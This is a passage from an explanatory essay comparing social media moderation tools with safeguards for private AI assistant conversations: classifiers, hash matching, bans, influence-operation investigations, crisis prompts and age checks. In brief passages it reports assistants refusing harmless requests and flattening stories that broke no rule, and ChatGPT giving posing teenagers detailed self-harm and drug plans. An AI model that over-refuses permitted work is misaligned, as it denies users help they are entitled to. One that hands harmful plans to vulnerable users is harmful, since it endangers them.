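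An appeal is also less useful against a refusal than against a takedown. When a platform restores a post, people can read it again. A student whose assistant refuses to help with an essay due tomorrow gains little if the company reverses the refusal next week. The student would do better to rephrase the request or use another assistant. Appeals matter more when a company suspends an account, because the user stays locked out until someone lifts the suspension. The company can also learn from appeals which harmless requests its model tends to refuse.

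### Detection by sharing patterns

Platforms can also find harmful posts by looking at how they spread. According to Forum AI's essay, by the former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, early classifiers examined words and images, but people evaded them by misspelling slurs, putting text inside pictures and changing their code words every week. Safety teams found behaviour more reliable. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and rely instead on the speed and pattern of resharing that suggested accounts were working together.

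The essay gives no figures for how well this worked, and other research suggests it has limits. Slaughter and colleagues point out that false posts spread further than true ones, but that true and false posts with similar reach spread in much the same pattern. Sharing patterns can therefore help a platform detect coordination or decide which posts to check first, but they can't reliably show that a post is false.

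Safety teams can't measure resharing in a private conversation, and an assistant has no separate ranking or recommendation system to inspect, only what the essay calls "one mess of weights emitting one monolithic response". They therefore have to rely much more on the content itself, which people learned to disguise on social media. This is less of a setback than it once would have been, because language models interpret content far better than early classifiers did. Companies can still look for accounts that behave alike, as Anthropic did when it found a network producing spam.

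Forum AI concludes that companies should put most of their safety effort into training and rely on checking answers only as a last resort. This recommendation might depend on Forum AI's commercial interest in evaluation, though its point about missing signals doesn't.

### Whether a model update is stronger than a takedown

One could object that AI companies don't need most of these tools because they can update the model. A takedown removes one post and may leave copies elsewhere, while an update can change the answer for everyone who asks later, however they phrase the question. This argument is strong when a mistake is common and its cause is known.

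But an update can also change answers unrelated to the mistake. Suppose an assistant gives a billion answers a week, including 1.2 million about fasting and migraine, and 5% of those, or 60,000, are wrong. If an update corrects all 60,000 but worsens one in 10,000 of the other answers, about 100,000 answers get worse. That may or may not matter more than the dangerous advice the update prevented. The company can test for such side effects before releasing the update, but only with questions it thinks to ask.

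Some users in the Reddit discussions noticed side effects of this kind, complaining that chatbots made their stories bland or cheerful even when the request broke no rule. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training that steers models towards widely accepted opinions, rather than to separate moderation filters. A bad update affects everyone who uses the model, and many of them may never notice, whereas a wrongly removed post affects one author, who usually finds out.

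An update may also fail to correct conversations that are already under way, because the new model reads the old answers before it replies. In Anthropic's test, described earlier, the newer models usually failed to correct them. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers keep the old version unless they install the new one.

Neither a takedown nor an update can undo what people have already read. A company could send a correction to users who received the dangerous fasting advice, but to find them it would have to search private conversations about people's health, and it could not identify anyone whose chats it had already deleted.

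## Moderation tools that carry over to assistants

Other moderation tools act on text, files, accounts or the design of a product, so they work without an audience. AI companies can use nearly all of them in private conversations, though most need some changes first.

### Written policies

In 2010, Dave Willner and about a dozen colleagues at Facebook deleted posts by hand, using a one-page checklist of banned material. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, Willner then began drafting rules that eventually grew to hundreds of pages, with thousands of moderators to enforce them.

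Longer rules did not make moderators consistent. In *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, a talk transcribed by Iyer (2024), Willner recalled asking 12 Facebook employees who had done this work for a year which images they would report as child sexual abuse. They agreed only about 40% of the time. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, moderators applied a ban on "sexually explicit" material to photos of people kissing and holding hands. Willner thinks people can't use a policy longer than about five or six pages.

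A language model can read a long policy every time it makes a decision and apply a new rule as soon as the company writes it, whereas older classifiers first need thousands of new examples. But if a model misreads a vague rule, it will make similar mistakes across conversations.

A platform's policy mainly covers what users may post, but an assistant's policy also has to describe how the company's own model should behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI's rules for under-18s also bar the model from calling itself a friend or encouraging emotional dependence.

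Some companies' terms lacked much more basic prohibitions. When eSafety questioned the four companion chatbot companies, Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit using its chatbot for instruction in suicide or self-harm, and Chub AI's did not prohibit encouraging suicide or self-harm.

### Classifiers

Most platform classifiers learn from moderators' past decisions, so they learn moderators' inconsistencies too. They can also rely too heavily on superficial clues. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, which filters chat on the streaming platform Twitch. In the dataset that produced most of AutoMod's false alarms, nearly 73% of the harmless messages it flagged contained profanity. AutoMod also caught a smaller share of hateful messages when the researchers included subtler examples.

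Language models have similar problems. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gave several of them the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. Two flagged it and one did not. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items respectively. Some of the test material fell outside what these models were designed to detect, so a company has to check that a filter covers the harms it wants to catch.

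#### Harm that builds up over many messages

Suppose a man spends an hour telling an assistant how much he hates a former manager, then asks which exit the staff use at the manager's office, and finally what time the office closes. He may be planning an attack, but a classifier that reads only his latest message will miss this, because the question about closing time is harmless on its own. Earlier messages can also make a question less worrying, for example if they show that he is writing a crime novel.

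The assistant's own behaviour can also change during a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether models follow a set of design requirements meant to prevent harmful behaviour. It identifies 229 real conversations, none longer than five turns, in which the assistant met the requirements at first but broke one in a later turn. The paper selected these conversations for that pattern, so the number doesn't show how common it is.

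One solution is to give the classifier the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several classifiers that work this way. It scored them by how often they rated a randomly chosen harmful conversation as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored almost 1 on artificial conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the same human-written conversations. A classifier that does well on artificial conversations therefore may not work on the chats of a company's users.

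Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes more computing. Over 50 messages, a classifier would process 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 messages instead of 50. Keeping a running estimate of risk and updating it after each message takes less computing. The researchers' own system works this way and scored 0.919 on the human-written conversations.

#### Why most flags can be wrong

When a harm is rare, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags, which matters when a company decides how to respond to a flag. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

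| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All conversations | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%, are harmful. If the company automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would ban about 11 innocent users for every guilty one, assuming one conversation per user. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

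The same classifier could still be good enough for a milder response. The assistant could ask what the user means, add a helpline number or answer more cautiously, and a mistake would only slightly inconvenience a harmless user. The company could also have people review the flagged conversations before it bans anyone. At five minutes per review, that would take about 900 hours for every million conversations screened.

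A second automatic check could reduce this work. If it kept 90% of the harmful conversations and cleared 95% of the harmless ones, about 810 harmful and 500 harmless conversations would remain, and 62% of the flags would be correct. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might wrongly flag a violent scene from a novel.

Platforms face the same problem, but they can start by reviewing the posts that are spreading fastest. An AI company can't rank private conversations by how many people will see them, so it has to judge how severe and urgent the possible harm is.

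Real products can perform at about this level. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on six kinds of harm. If 1% of messages were harmful, 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct in three categories: bullying, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and recruiting people to move stolen money. At the 0.1% rate in the example above, only about 2% to 5% would be correct with the same error rates. The service had no false positives in the other three categories, but the samples were too small to rule out a rate of 3.2%.

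The service also missed about one harmful English case in nine. For gambling, its risk scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. The fault was in how the service turned scores into actions, and a company can correct that without training a new classifier.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a harm is. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) measured how often users were abusive or coercive towards assistants. Its detectors flagged 3.00% of users' messages, but the estimate fell to 0.90% after the researchers checked samples of the flags and adjusted for errors. A company that published the raw rate would have reported more than three times the adjusted estimate.

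### Matching known illegal files

Platforms detect known images of child sexual abuse with software such as PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a short code called a perceptual hash. The code stays similar if someone resizes or slightly edits the image. The platform compares it with a database of codes from images that reviewers have already confirmed as illegal. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score because the platform doesn't have to judge what a new image shows.

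Hash matching works well when the same files keep circulating. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, cite an estimate that several hundred thousand abuse images have historically been recirculated. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a hash database for violent extremist material. By early 2024, it held more than 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Anthropic has joined the forum, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*.

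Matching files against known harmful material works the same way for uploads to an assistant as it does on social media. Character.AI told eSafety that it used PhotoDNA on uploads to all its image models, while Chub AI used other matching tools on only some of its models. Nomi accepted image uploads but did not check them against known material.

A newly generated image has no earlier copy in a database, and most conversations contain no file at all, so companies need classifiers for both, with the errors described above. Kelley and colleagues also describe a day in 2023 when the American clearing house for abuse reports received a million reports, mostly because of one viral meme. Staff could cope only because software grouped the copies. A million different AI-generated images would be much harder to handle.

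### Warnings and bans

A platform can warn a user who breaks its rules, suspend the account or ban it permanently. Someone banned from social media can lose an audience built over years. An assistant's user has no followers, and can often open another account or switch to another assistant. A ban may still matter to someone who has paid for the service or stored months of work in it.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks or its own investigators identified them. Such totals show that a company enforces its rules, but they don't measure how much misuse it prevents, since some banned users may have returned. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

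Penalties also vary between companies. Nomi suspended users for seven days when they repeatedly asked for child abuse material, a penalty eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material. Character.AI banned or suspended users if it detected new abuse material in its model's replies, but not if it detected only a request. A company can have reason to act against a user who tries to obtain such material even if the model refuses.

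Banning a user from a platform usually protects other people, but in a private conversation with an assistant, the user may be the one at risk. Banning someone for discussing suicide would end a conversation in which the assistant might have helped, and could discourage them from telling anyone else. Companies therefore need different responses for people who threaten others and people who need help.

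### Investigating coordinated misuse

Platforms can detect coordinated accounts by their sharing patterns. On an assistant, investigators look for similarities in the accounts' requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public debate). In one, a single person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A program requested headlines and stories in fixed-size batches, a pattern investigators can look for even when the account details differ.

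Another operation had no shared account infrastructure or visible coordination, but Anthropic still connected its participants to an Iranian opposition movement, partly through their work for the movement's media outlets. The participants had also used the same playbook and a shared platform for AI agents.

An investigation can start when a classifier flags an account or an outsider sends a tip about one. Investigators look for distinctive habits in the account, such as a reused set of instructions, and then search for other accounts with the same combination of habits. If three unrelated habits each appeared in one account in 1,000, only one account in a billion would have all three by chance. But habits are often related because people copy templates from one another, so investigators need other evidence before they conclude that one group runs all the accounts.

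Similar behaviour does not prove deception either. One operator in Kenya used the same method to write political posts and to promote shops. The political posts were deceptive because the operator presented them as spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. A marketing agency that openly works for its clients might write batches of posts that are just as uniform.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, after an investigation the company tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and, where relevant, shares what it has learned with governments, other companies and the public. Sharing matters because an AI company may see an operation being planned but can't track it once the material leaves the assistant, while social media platforms usually see only that later stage.

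Public evidence therefore still helps. One network of about 70 fake news sites was exposed partly because it published nearly identical articles within three minutes. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators linked ChatGPT accounts to posts on X. The users had also uploaded internal work reports that described their aims.

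Most of the content in these investigations attracted little genuine engagement, but many influence campaigns fail to attract an audience anyway, so this doesn't show that the bans worked. In Anthropic's cases, the widest reach came through state broadcasters that already had an audience. Some operations also get further than their social media engagement suggests. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the publications had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

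AI companies can report only the operations they find. They can't see what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers, so the cases they disclose may not be typical.

### Crisis prompts

Some platforms show a helpline number when a user searches for content about suicide. An assistant can do the same, but it also has to decide what to say next, and the number is not enough if it then gives dangerous instructions. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury.

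The companion companies that eSafety questioned used different triggers. Character.AI directed all users to help if they used a listed term related to suicide or self-harm. For under-18s, it also ran a classifier on the model's replies. A list is easy to run and check, but it misses indirect statements and may flag a student's essay about suicide prevention.

Chai used a classifier that tried to identify what the user intended. If it flagged a message, a different model answered. Chai told eSafety that this model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", but eSafety counted Chai among the three companies that did not refer users to help. A company and a regulator can apparently disagree about what counts as a referral, so publishing the wording that users see would be useful.

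None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a message expresses positive or negative feelings. Chai considered it unsuitable for fiction, where characters may be miserable without the user being in danger. That is a reasonable objection to relying on sentiment alone, but a lasting change in a user's mood could still be one of several signs of danger.

The base-rate example supports a low threshold for offering help, since an unnecessary helpline number does little harm. But too many prompts might teach people to ignore them or to avoid the words that trigger them. None of these disclosures shows whether people who saw a prompt contacted anyone or were safer afterwards. A company could learn more by comparing prompts and asking users who agree to a follow-up what they did next.

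### Age checks and parental controls

Social media companies began by asking users their age, which a child can easily lie about. eSafety found that between July and September 2025, the four companion services relied on the same question or on app-store ratings, and none had robust age checks. In its 2026 survey, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant intended for adults.

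AI companies have adopted stricter measures sooner than social media companies did. Broadband Breakfast notes that Instagram introduced teen accounts only in 2024, 12 years after Meta bought it, a much longer delay than OpenAI's. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically gives the teen version of ChatGPT to anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18.

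#### Prediction or documents

Age prediction estimates a user's age from information such as how they use the service. A document check compares the user with an official record, such as a passport. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 of an assistant's million users are under 18, and age prediction identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. The teen version would then have 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and 10,000 minors would remain in the adult version. Companies should publish their real rates, including separate rates for people close to 18, who are hardest to classify.

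A third of the people in the teen version would be adults. That is a much smaller share of mistakes than in the earlier example, because minors are far more common than harmful conversations. These mistakes also do less harm, as long as adults can easily correct them. The opposite mistake may be more serious, because a vulnerable teenager would get the adult version without anyone noticing.

A document check should make fewer errors about adults who have valid documents, but a teenager can borrow a parent's, and some adults have none. Its error rate therefore depends on how well the company confirms that the document belongs to the user, and on whether people who can't complete the check count as errors.

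Documents also create a greater privacy risk, because they can link someone's legal identity to conversations about their health or relationships. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor had used to review age disputes. Deleting documents promptly reduces the risk, but users have to trust the company to do it.

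Age prediction avoids collecting documents but requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour, possibly including what they say in private. A combined system could start with prediction and ask for documents only from people who dispute the result. In the example, at most 45,000 adults would need to show a document, instead of all 900,000, but the company would still analyse everyone's behaviour.

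#### What changes for a younger user

On a platform, a teen account mainly limits who can contact the user and what appears in the feed. A teen account for an assistant can also change how the assistant talks. Constantin reports that ChatGPT for Teens gives more frequent break reminders, which emphasise that ChatGPT is an AI and that users don't have to answer it immediately. Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, can switch on at set times.

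Parents and teenagers can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Quiet hours carry over easily from social media platforms, but like daily time limits, they restrict homework and harmful conversations alike. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures despite these protections.

Controls that show parents what a teenager does are harder to adapt to assistants, because a transcript of conversations reveals much more than a list of accounts the teenager follows. A teenager whose parents can read every conversation might not ask for help with abuse at home, but parents with no access could miss an emergency. The company could instead alert parents only to serious risks, though it would have to consider whether telling a parent could put the teenager in danger.

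Parental controls also depend on parents using them. When eSafety issued its notices, it found that age checks in Apple's App Store applied only when parental controls were on. Default protections reach more children, including those whose parents don't know which assistants they use.

### Which tools transfer

The table covers private conversations only.

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
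| Takedown | No | The only reader has usually seen the answer |
| Downranking | No | There is no feed of answers to rank |
| Limits on resharing | No | Nobody is resharing the answer |
| Fact-check labels | No | The company can correct its own model's answer |
| Community Notes | No | No outside volunteers can see the answer |
| Detection by sharing patterns | No | Accounts do not share posts |
| Reports from users | With changes | Usually only the user can report, and may be satisfied |
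| Appeals | With changes | Useful after bans, often too slow after refusals |
| Written policies | With changes | They must also govern the model's behaviour |
| Classifiers | With changes | They need the whole conversation |
| Matching known illegal files | Unchanged for uploads | The same file produces a similar hash |
| Warnings and bans | With changes | The user may be the person at risk |
| Investigation of coordinated misuse | With changes | Requests replace sharing as evidence |
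| Crisis prompts | With changes | The rest of the answer must also be safe |
| Age prediction | With changes | It may draw on private conversations |
| Document checks | Unchanged | They verify the person, not the content |
| Parental time limits | Unchanged | They don't depend on content |
| Parental monitoring | With changes | Transcripts reveal more than a list of contacts |
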